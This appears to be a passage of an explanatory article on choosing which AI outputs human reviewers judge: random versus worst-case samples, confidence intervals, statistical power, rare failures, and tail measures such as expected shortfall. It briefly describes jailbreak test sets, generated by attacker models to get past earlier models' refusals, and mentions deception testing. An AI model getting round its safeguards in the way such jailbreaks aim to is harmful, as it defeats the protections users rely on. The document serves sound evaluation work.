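# Random samples and worst cases in human evaluation: what each can show when two AI systems are compared

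## Two ways to pick outputs for human review

In human evaluation of AI systems, people judge what a system produces, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two translations reads better. Developers also score outputs with software and with other AI models, and they use human judgements to check those cheaper methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but says that they are expensive and slow and that experts are often needed.

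The drawbacks matter most when a team has to compare two versions of the same system. It can run the old and new versions on thousands of prompts (user inputs such as questions, instructions or documents to translate), but it has money for perhaps three hundred human judgements, so someone has to choose which outputs the reviewers will see. If the team picks outputs at random, the reviewers may spend most of their time confirming that ordinary outputs are fine. They will find plenty of faults if the team sends them the outputs most likely to be bad, but the proportions will be a poor guide to ordinary use.

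*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) formally defines the problem of choosing which test items humans should judge when comparing natural language generation (NLG) systems. Each item costs money to judge, and the budget is too small to cover the whole large set. The task is to find a subset that fits the budget and on which human judges would rank the systems the same way as on the full set.

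Most researchers appear to pick outputs at random. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,404 papers from three language-technology conferences and found 270 in which people judged only part of the data. The researchers had sampled at random in 60.7 per cent of those papers. They did not report how they had sampled in the other 39.3 per cent, so readers cannot tell what those scores describe.

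### Populations, samples and rules

The *population* is everything the team wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every prompt that users sent last month. A *random sample* consists of the outputs for prompts drawn by chance from a stated population, where each prompt has the same known probability of selection. If a team picks 300 prompts out of 10,000 by lottery, that probability is 3 per cent. A *failure-focused sample*, also called a worst-case sample, consists of outputs that the team picks because they are bad or it expects them to be.

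The *selection rule* is the exact procedure that decides which prompts or outputs reviewers see, such as "draw 300 at random" or "take the 300 outputs with the lowest automatic scores". A rule can produce *selection bias*, a systematic gap between the result on the reviewed cases and the result on the whole population. Reviewing more cases under the same rule does not generally remove this bias.

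In a *paired comparison*, reviewers judge both systems on the same prompts, so neither gets an easier set. Pairing doesn't control how the team chose those prompts, and the selection can still be lopsided.

The choice of population needs as much care as the sampling. WMT, a yearly conference, runs a large machine-translation contest. For the 2025 round, the organisers aimed for about 9,000 words from each kind of text, including news, social media posts and transcribed speech, so that no one kind would dominate the average (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Giving each kind roughly equal weight is sensible for a contest, but a company whose customers mostly translate news would want different proportions.

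Developers of current models use both kinds of sample, sometimes in one document. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), the safety testing report that accompanied the model, OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing them, which it described as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". To measure deceptive behaviour, it used prompts meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use. A team can check whether such a sample is representative, as OpenAI did by rerunning an earlier model on the same distribution of prompts. The rates differed from those the model had shown in the original traffic, so OpenAI warned of probable bias even in this sample.

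### Two systems that are equally good

Suppose an old system, A, and a new one, B, each answer the same 10,000 prompts once, and reviewers mark each of the 20,000 outputs as a success or a failure.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| **A succeeds** | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Systems A and B each fail on 500 prompts, or 5 per cent, but B succeeds on 300 prompts that A failed and fails on 300 that A handled. Users will think B a step backwards or a clear improvement depending on which of these prompts they rely on.

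A real team sees only part of this table. A random sample of 300 prompts would contain, on average, 6 on which both systems fail, 9 on which only A fails, 9 on which only B fails and 276 on which neither does. Any single sample will differ from these averages, and a *confidence interval* shows how far the true value may plausibly lie from the estimate. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If reviewers find 15 failures by one system in their 300 prompts, the estimate is 5 per cent and the interval runs from about 3 to 8 per cent. The interval accounts for chance in a random draw but not for selection bias.

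The luck of the draw can change how systems rank. Ruan and colleagues took 16 datasets that already had human scores, sampled each at random five times, and found that the ranking changed between draws in 14 of them (87.5 per cent). The figure sounds worse than it is, because these datasets typically held several systems and a swap between two near-equals counts as a change. Still, Ruan and colleagues point out that a researcher can draw several random samples and keep the one with the most pleasing result, which would still look like an ordinary random sample. Fixing both the selection rule and the draw before anyone judges an output prevents this.

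### Four questions that a review may answer

"How good is the system?" covers at least four questions, and a sample that answers one of them may be useless for another.

- How good is the system on average?
- How often does it fail? The share of all outputs in a population that show a given failure is the *prevalence* of that failure.
- How bad are its worst outputs? Statisticians call the worst few per cent the *tail*.
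- Which of two systems is better?

Suppose reviewers score outputs from 1 to 5. One translation system earns a 4 on every document. Another earns a 5 on 95 documents in 100 and a 1 on the remaining five, where it reverses the meaning of the text. The second system has the higher average, 4.8 against 4.0, but it also has all the serious failures and by far the worse tail. It is probably the better choice for skimming foreign news and clearly the worse one for translating dosage instructions. The team therefore can't answer the fourth question until it says which of the other three it cares about. The organisers of the test suites at WMT, collections of texts that each probe one weakness, give as a reason for their work that serious flaws can get "hidden in the average".

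The size of an improvement also depends on whether reviewers count claims or whole responses. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained a factual error only 3 per cent less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to include an error. The first figure is more useful to a reader who cares about the typical claim, and the second to one who needs a whole answer free of error.

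Ranking two systems can be easier than measuring either one. Zouhar and colleagues judge a subset by how closely its ranking of systems matches the ranking on the full data, so a subset can do well by their standard while badly misstating every system's failure rate. Developers also rely on this distinction when they publish results on hard prompts. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its difficult safety prompts do not represent average traffic, and offers earlier models' scores as a guide to relative performance. Whether a comparison on selected outputs also holds for the full data depends on the selection rule, especially on whether it treats both systems alike.

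### What goes into a selection rule

A lottery ignores everything about a prompt and its outputs. Other rules use some information, and they differ in which information they use.

**The prompt alone.** The organisers of the 2025 WMT contest wanted harder tests, because modern systems did too well on easy ones. They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over each document and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality, then read through the selection and removed garbled texts. Kocmi and colleagues report that, for speech, the organisers discarded 90 per cent of the documents by score and about two thirds of the remainder by hand. This method works before anyone knows which systems will compete, and it avoids running every system on every candidate text. It also cannot target one competitor's mistakes,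 although the difficulty predictor may well reflect the weaknesses of the older systems it learned from.

**One system's outputs.** Choosing cases by one system's outputs is natural when a new version replaces an old one, because use of the old version has left a record of its failures. OpenAI built its difficult safety prompts around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". For another test it assembled jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Attacker models had generated these prompts under instructions to defeat past GPT models. Two older models scored lower than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said was expected given the origin of the prompts. Some of the gap may be real progress, but a set built from one system's failures will tend to favour the other system even when the two are equal.

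**Both systems' outputs.** The team runs both systems on every prompt, scores all the outputs automatically and sends reviewers the prompts with the lowest average score. This rule treats the two systems equally, provided the automatic score doesn't favor one of them. Zouhar and colleagues tested a version for larger groups of systems and pointed out that it is weak for ranking, because a prompt on which every system does very badly helps little to rank them, just like one on which every system does very well.

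**The difference between the outputs.** To avoid collecting judgements on such prompts, a team can select those on which the systems' automatic scores differ most or the texts themselves are least alike. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) used text similarity in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. Their procedure compares two models' responses to every instruction in a large pool and picks the instructions with the least similar responses, with a penalty for instructions that resemble those already chosen. People then choose the better response or declare a tie. Feng and colleagues observe that in a tie, both responses may be good in different ways or both may fail in different ways. Two good poems on the same subject can share very few words, for example, so a prompt selected because the responses differ does not necessarily reveal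 a failure.

**User complaints.** Anthropic advises teams with a product already in use to turn the reports in their bug tracker and support queue into test cases. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start for a first test set, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show in a small sample. Complaints reflect actual use, but they leave out faults that users don't notice or don't bother to report. Users may report a broken table but miss a confident false statement. And because people can only complain about a system they already use, the list usually contains the old version's faults and none of the new one's.

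With any of these rules, a team can still estimate ordinary performance if it gives every prompt some chance of selection, records those chances and reweights the results accordingly. It cannot do this if it takes only the worst cases from the top of a list, because the other prompts had no chance of being selected.

### Two meanings of "regression"

In software, a *regression* is something that worked before an update and fails after it. The 300 prompts on which only B fails are regressions, even though B is no worse than A overall. To catch regressions, developers rerun a fixed set of cases, called a *regression suite*, on every new version. Anthropic distinguishes these suites from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate because they contain tasks the system still struggles with. A regression suite should have a pass rate close to 100 per cent, so that any drop signals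 that something has broken.

In statistics, *regression to the mean* is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme score to score less extremely when measured again. Language models commonly give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs, and Anthropic mentions tasks on which an agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time and others on which it might succeed half the time. If a system has just failed on 100 prompts of the second kind and is run on them again unchanged, it will pass about 50.

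## What a random sample shows, and what it misses

In the worked example of systems A and B, every prompt has the same 3 per cent chance of selection, so a random sample of 300 contains, on average, 15 of A's 500 failures. That is 5 per cent of the sample, which is A's true failure rate. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased* because its average over all the samples the team could have drawn equals the true value. The estimated difference between the two systems is also unbiased, and it averages zero because the systems are equally good.

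But the team draws only one sample, and only about one draw in ten contains exactly 15 of A's failures. In about nine draws out of ten, one system fails on more of the sampled prompts, and in more than a quarter of draws the gap is at least five prompts. A manager who picks the system with fewer failures will nearly always find a winner here, even though neither system is better.

The *standard error* measures the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For pass-or-fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share and n is the number of outputs. With a share of 5 per cent and 300 outputs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs.

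### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a failure affects a proportion p of outputs. The probability that n independent, randomly drawn outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that reviewers see it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the failure affects one output in 1,000, reviewers who read 300 outputs have a 26 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^300). For a 95 per cent chance, they need to read 2,995 outputs, enough to bring 0.999^n down to 0.05.

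| Prevalence | Chance of at least one case in 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A random sample of 300 outputs is a good way to find common faults, including ones that nobody thought to look for, but a poor way to find rare ones. If a system had 20 separate faults, each appearing in 0.1 per cent of outputs, a team reviewing 300 outputs would find about five of them on average. A second team reviewing its own 300 outputs would probably find a rather different set.

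Rare failures can still matter, because a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce a one-in-1,000 failure about 1,000 times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that would appear about a hundred times in ten billion prompts but probably not at all in a test set of a million. By the formula above, the chance that the test set would include even one is about 1 per cent. Developers may try to forecast such rates from production traffic, but human reviewers have no realistic chance of finding these failures by reading random outputs.

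### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers find no failures in 300 outputs, the estimated failure rate is zero. The true rate may well be higher, and the detection formula gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, a sample of n outputs has no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

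Under the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n outputs contains no failures, the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is 1 per cent for 300 outputs and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. If systems A and B each have no failures in 300 outputs, one could still fail ten times as often as the other, for example at 0.5 per cent against 0.05 per cent.

When s is zero, the standard error formula gives an error of zero, as if the team had proved the system perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise its use on small tests. In their simulations, where the true scores were known, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true score 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near zero. For a clean sample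 of 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.3 per cent, a slightly more cautious upper limit than the rule of three gives.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

Seeing a failure once is much easier than showing that one system produces it more often than another. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For two separate random samples, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

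n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of outputs per system and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square brackets hold the chance variation in the two systems' results. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

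To tell a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, the team needs about 23,500 outputs per system (7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001). That many outputs would produce, on average, about 24 failures from the better system and 47 from the worse. With 300 outputs per system, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6. If the systems fail independently, the better one shows fewer failures in only about 36 per cent of reviews of this smaller size. The two tie in 48 per cent, usually because neither fails, and the better system looks worse in about 15 per cent.

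A paired comparison, in which both systems answer the same prompts, requires fewer outputs. Suppose engineers improve B so that it fails on 200 of the prompts that A handles, down from 300, and nothing else changes. The failure rates are now 5 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B. Two separate samples would need about 6,700 outputs per system, but a paired comparison would need only about 3,900. Pairing helps because the two systems tend to find the same prompts hard, so much of the luck in drawing an easy or a hard set cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired design typically needed less than half as many prompts (the median ratio was 2.15). Even with pairing, a small review is not enough to compare rare failures. If the system with a 0.2 per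 cent failure rate failed on every prompt that the 0.1 per cent system failed on, the team would still need about 7,800 prompts.

Another way to reduce noise is to run each prompt several times and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. This is attractive when software does the grading, but when people do it, ten answers to each question require 1,980 judgements per system. Using those judgements on 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable difference to about 4.2 points. A team that pays by the judgement is therefore generally better off adding prompts than repeating them.

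### Low power in human evaluation

Human evaluations have long been too small to measure the differences they are meant to detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings on a scale, from 41 papers at a 2019 language-technology conference. In 69 per cent of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design was 100 items with three raters each. Card and colleagues simulated that design using the variation in several large sets of human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lacked adequate power unless the systems differed by about 0.2, which is a very large gap between two versions of the same product.

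Low power also distorts the differences that researchers do find. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, where 65 per cent of people prefer system B. A study of 25 people would have a power of about 30 per cent. Its result would be significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72 per cent, chose the same system, so every significant result in B's favour would exaggerate its lead. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see only the exaggerated differences.

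Collecting more judgements increases statistical power, but slowly. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, studied human judgements of news summaries. For pairs of systems with close automatic scores, power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries and about 0.50 with 500.

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, are more optimistic. They had people rank three models' summaries of 100 articles from each of three news sources, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those articles. They report that the preferred model in each pair was always the same with 50 articles as with all 100. A team that expects a wide gap can reasonably start with 50, but the result is harder to believe for narrow gaps. One pair stood at 54 to 46 on the full set, and by a simple calculation random sets of 50 should reverse a lead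 that small roughly one time in five. Agreement with the original 100 articles also doesn't show that a larger set would give the same result. Shaib and colleagues themselves found that the size of a model's lead varied considerably between small sets.

Current models often perform at close to the same level. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a machine-graded test with 12,032 questions, and found that the test was too small to detect gaps of the observed size with 80 per cent power for four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Three hundred human judgements are very unlikely to separate models that close, unless the judgements capture a difference that the test's right-or-wrong scores miss.

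### Ranking systems with a more even sample

The unstable rankings that Ruan and colleagues found in 14 of 16 datasets are consistent with this. Their data covered 137 systems and 44 kinds of human score. In one part of the study, they drew three random halves of each dataset and compared each half's ranking of the systems with the ranking from the full data. When they ranked three dialogue systems on naturalness, each half had only 30 items, and one half reproduced the full ranking while another exactly reversed it. For two sets of 200 stories, the random halves mostly reproduced the full ranking.

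Ruan and colleagues blame part of the instability on random draws that happen to bunch together, with too many similar items. Their remedy, the Constrained Active Sampling Framework, spreads the selection over the whole range of quality:

1. Software scores the systems' outputs for every item and ranks the items by average quality.
2. The procedure cuts this ranking into as many equal blocks as there are items to pick, and takes one item from each block. It prefers the item at the start of the block but passes over items whose outputs closely resemble ones it has already picked.
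3. People judge the chosen items. A statistical model learns from their scores how to predict human judgement from eight automatic measures, then ranks the remaining items again for the next round.

Five rounds of 10 per cent each cover half the dataset. Ruan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of systems in two rankings. Tau is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, 0 if as many agree as disagree, and −1 if all are reversed. Their procedure averaged 0.83, which means it put roughly 92 pairs in 100 in the right order. Random sampling averaged 0.68, or roughly 84 pairs in 100. Their procedure identified the best system in 93 per cent of cases, and random sampling did so in 76 per cent. They describe the gain in tau as 41 per cent, but a rise from 0.68 to 0.83 is 22 per cent.

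The real advantage may be smaller still. The procedure's score drops to 0.76 with four equal rounds and to 0.72 with six. There is no obvious reason why five rounds should work best, so some of the gain is probably due to a lucky choice of settings. The advantage also varies across fixed sample sizes. At 250 items the procedure scored 0.77 against 0.66 for random sampling, but at 100 items both scored 0.75. Ruan and colleagues advise against using the procedure for samples below about 50 items, because the statistical model then has too little data to learn from.

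With the recommended settings, the procedure always picks the same items from the same data, so researchers can't keep redrawing until they like the result. But an ordinary confidence interval no longer applies, because it relies on a random draw. Stratified designs also spread a sample over the population, but they still draw at random within each group.

### Outputs that come in clusters

The formulas above assume that outputs are independent, but outputs often come in clusters, such as several questions about one document or several prompts from one user. If a system misreads a document, it may get every question about it wrong, so reviewers may mark five failures that all come from one problem. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test.

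In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a model's score varies on school maths problems when many of them are variants of the same template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten problems from each.

A standard formula from survey research estimates the loss. If each cluster contributes m outputs, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike results within a cluster are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Suppose a team reviews five prompts from each of 60 users, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 1.8, so the 300 judgements give about as much precision as 167 independent ones. If possible, the team should instead review one prompt from each of 300 users.

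### Random about the wrong thing

A random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Suppose a team draws its prompts from English-language logs, but a tenth of the product's actual use is in Portuguese. System A fails on 2 per cent of English prompts and 20 per cent of Portuguese ones, while System B fails on 3 per cent in either language. A looks better in the English sample, but in actual use it fails 3.8 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for B. Drawing 30,000 English prompts instead of 300 would only make the team more confident that A is better.

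The sampling method can cause the same problem even when the pool is right. Qiu also studied a test made up of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. He simulated a plan that picks projects with equal probability and then picks tasks at random within them. Because the projects differ greatly in size, a task from a small project is more likely to be picked than one from a large project. The scores were 3 to 4 points too low on average. When the plan took all 40 of its tasks from a single project, nine of the 12 projects were too small to supply them, so their tasks had no chance of selection, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

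Teams often have no good list of future prompts to draw from. Logs of past use leave out future customers, and prompts written by staff reflect what staff think of asking. Public tests are a doubtful substitute. Bowyer and colleagues observe that many large ones consist of fairly simple questions and generally don't represent what people use language models for. These gaps matter most for rare failures, because the missing kinds of prompts may be the ones that cause them.

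The team also has to decide what the outputs are for. When Shaib and colleagues asked people simply to rank news summaries, StableLM beat GPT-4 on only 21 per cent of articles. When they asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, StableLM won on most of the same articles. The team could not have learned which of those questions its users care about from even a perfectly random sample of articles.

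## What the worst cases show

One bad output, such as a medical chatbot's recommendation of a lethal dose, proves that a system can fail in that way, however the output was found. A deliberate search usually finds such an output sooner than random sampling does. A failure that affects one output in 1,000 will probably not appear in a random sample of 300. But a pool of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten such failures, and reviewers would see all ten if an automatic score ranked them among the worst 300.

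With a few dozen failures, reviewers can sort them by type, judge how severe they get and often work out why they happen. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. An AI judge attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. It attributed another 8 per cent to solving the well-known version of a riddle and missing a changed detail, or to accepting a false premise. In 42 of 132 errors on simple text procedures, the model had worked out the right result and then stated a different one.

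Different kinds of failure also respond to different remedies. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its score on their strictest measure rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on image tasks. Longer reasoning therefore does little to correct misread images. The labels for the causes of failure are approximate because people only spot-checked them, but a second AI judge chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases.

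### Why the failures do not add up to a rate

Suppose a team ranks 10,000 outputs by automatic score, reviews the lowest 300 and finds 200 failures. The 67 per cent failure rate among those 300 mostly reflects how well the score picked out failures. The team knows that at least 200 of the 10,000 outputs, or 2 per cent, are failures, but it doesn't know how many more there are, because nobody has read the other 9,700. If those contain another 1,000 failures, the true rate is 12 per cent.

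The proportions of different kinds of failure are an equally unreliable guide to ordinary use. Images accompany 58 per cent of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a product whose users rarely upload pictures would have a different mix of failures. Kelly and colleagues say that their prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

A search that finds no failures is better evidence that there are none if the search was thorough. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that testing cannot prove a program free of faults unless it tries every input. They relate how much to trust a clean test to how readily the program's faults show up in testing. Suppose a team thinks a certain fault is as likely to be present as absent. If its search would catch the fault 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability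 of the fault from 50 to 9 per cent. If the search would catch it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability is still 44 per cent. A team can estimate its catch rate by hiding known failures among the outputs and counting how many the search finds, although this reveals little about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Fault-finding and reliability

Software engineers debated the same choice long before language models. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes tests meant to find failures from tests meant to establish confidence. A tester looking for failures tries peculiar inputs, and so learns little about daily operation from the results. The paper examines partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries some from each. If a program passes 100 tests, one per class, the tester can be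 confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million passes on inputs drawn from ordinary use.

Partition testing wasn't even much better at finding failures. In one family of simulations, random testing was always at least 80 per cent as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when it put extra tests where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on suspect code, such as code with a history of failure or code by the least experienced programmer.

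Finding a fault is useful mainly because someone can then fix it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked how often a program would still fail in use after its developers had fixed every fault that testing exposed. They compared *debug testing*, which looks for inputs likely to cause failure, with *operational testing*, which draws inputs as often as they occur in real use. Suppose fault i affects a share qᵢ of ordinary inputs, and each debug test has a probability dᵢ of exposing it. After T tests and the resulting fixes, the expected failure rate in use is

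- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T with debug testing
- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T with operational testing

Each fault contributes its own failure rate multiplied by the chance that all T tests miss it.

Suppose a system has one common fault, which affects 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, and 50 obscure ones, which affect 0.001 per cent each. A failure-focused review is good at finding the obscure faults, with a 1 per cent chance of exposing each one per output reviewed, but its chance of exposing the common fault is only 0.1 per cent. The formulas give these averages for 300 outputs:

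| | Faults found | Failure rate after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1.05% |
| Random sample | 1.1 | 0.10% |
| Failure-focused sample | 47.8 | 0.74% |

The failure-focused team fixes more than 40 times as many faults but delivers a system that fails seven times as often. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare" because testing appears to succeed while doing almost no good.

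Now suppose the system has only ten faults, each affecting 0.01 per cent of prompts, so that the failure rate starts at 0.1 per cent. Each prompt in the failure-focused review again has a 1 per cent chance of exposing each fault. A random sample of 300 hardly changes the failure rate, while the failure-focused review reduces it to about 0.005 per cent. Fault-finding improves reliability more than random sampling does when it is more likely to find the faults that cause most failures in use. It is also the only practical option when every remaining fault is too rare for random tests to find.

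Good instincts about where faults lie may not be enough to reach a reliability target. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program fails on 1.5 per cent of inputs because of one large fault and five small ones. The developers can run only six tests and want to bring the rate down to 1 per cent, which means finding either the large fault or all five small ones. A debug tester who has an even chance of exposing each small fault has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, against 9 per cent for operational testing. But this tester has only a 4 per cent chance of reaching the target, against 6 per cent for operational testing.

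The model assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else. This is optimistic for language models, because retraining to fix one fault can cause others. The model also measures a fault's importance only by how often it causes failure. Removing a fault that produces a lethal recommendation once in 100,000 answers would barely change the overall failure rate, but the team should still fix it. Hamlet and Taylor made an exception for catastrophic failures, which they thought only targeted tests could address, because ordinary use may reveal them too late.

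### Comparing each system's worst outputs

The number of faults found is a poor way to choose between two systems, since it depends heavily on how people searched for them. A fairer method is to run both systems on the same prompts, score all the outputs in the same way and compare the worst 5 per cent of each system's outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes explicit that a tail depends on the measure and the distribution of prompts as well as the model. The two systems will usually do worst on different prompts, so judging both on the prompts where system A did worst would favour system B.

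*Expected shortfall* is the average score of the worst x per cent of a system's outputs, for a stated x. The term comes from finance, where analysts also call it conditional value at risk. To calculate it for the worst 5 per cent, the team sorts the system's n scores from lowest to highest and averages the first 0.05n.

In a new example, system A scores 4.2 on 98 per cent of its outputs and 1 on the other 2 per cent, while system B always scores 4.1.

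| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.98 × 4.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 4.14 | 4.10 |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | (2 × 1 + 3 × 4.2) / 5 = 2.92 | 4.10 |

Although A is better on average, B has the better expected shortfall at the 5 per cent cutoff. That cutoff is arbitrary, but the result is the same at any cutoff below 64 per cent.

Whether the team should go by the average or the worst cases depends on how much harm a failure does. For every failure, A produces 49 outputs that score 0.1 points higher than B's. Those gains total 4.9 points, against a loss of 3.1 on the failure, so A has the higher average. But 1 is the lowest score reviewers can give, whether the output is useless or dangerous. If one failure does more harm than 49 barely noticeable improvements do good, the team should choose B. This is likely when people act on outputs without checking them. The average is the better guide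 for brainstorming slogans, where a user can spot a bad suggestion and ask for another.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied expected shortfall to 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored the answers for problems such as bias and unreliability, and a formula combined the scores into a measure of risk. Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide the worst behaviour. Their results support this less strongly than they suggest, because average risk and expected shortfall rank the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. In that pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher expected shortfall (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues propose ruling out any model whose expected shortfall exceeds a set limit, however good its average.

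The formula averages every score at or below the 5 per cent cutoff, which is risky with human ratings because many outputs share the same score. System A's cutoff is 4.2, and all its outputs score 4.2 or less, so the formula would return its overall average of 4.14. The team has to average exactly the worst 5 per cent of outputs instead.

Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than an average, because most judgements don't count towards it. In a random sample of 300 outputs, the worst 5 per cent is 15 outputs. On average, 6 of A's 15 would be failures, but a sample with two failures would give an expected shortfall of 3.77, and one with ten would give 2.07. If A failed on only 0.2 per cent of outputs, more than half of such samples would contain no failures, and A would appear to have the better tail. Generating far more outputs and using an automatic score to select the worst for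 human review saves judgements, but the comparison then depends on the size of the pool and on what the score can detect.

### The worst wording of a prompt

Some researchers look for the worst result among several versions of the same request. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reword each request ten times, and people corrected the results. They ran seven models on all 11 wordings, and an AI judge estimated how often each model's answer would beat one from a version of GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2 per cent on average, but 9.4 per cent when they counted only its worst wording of each request. Gemma-1.1-7b-it had a higher average (31.0) but a lower worst score (8.7), so the two measures ranked these models in opposite orders, though by small margins.

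The models in that study are now very old, but newer models still have the problem. Kelly and colleagues arranged their prompts in 136 families of four close variants. Their strictest score counts a family only if the model succeeds on all four prompts four times each, 16 successes in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 97.8 per cent of single tries and 92.4 per cent of families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 91.2 per cent of single tries and 63.0 per cent of families, so the gap between the two models was 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on families.

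Some of this widening occurs simply because small error rates compound over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were scattered at random, its 97.8 per cent would fall to about 70 per cent. It does much better because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts. Two systems with the same average can therefore differ in reliability, depending on whether they fail every time on a few prompts or occasionally on many. In practice, the strict score mostly preserved the ranking by single tries. Only two pairs of neighbours, each less than a point apart, changed places.

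The two studies differ on whether models share the same weak spots. Cao and colleagues found that the three Llama models had the same worst wording for only about 2 per cent of requests, and that all seven models almost never did. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed on the same member of a family, and in one family 15 of 18 models failed on the same prompt. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues changed only the wording, while Kelly and colleagues also changed details such as the layout of a picture, which could make one variant harder for every model.

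### Pools of different sizes

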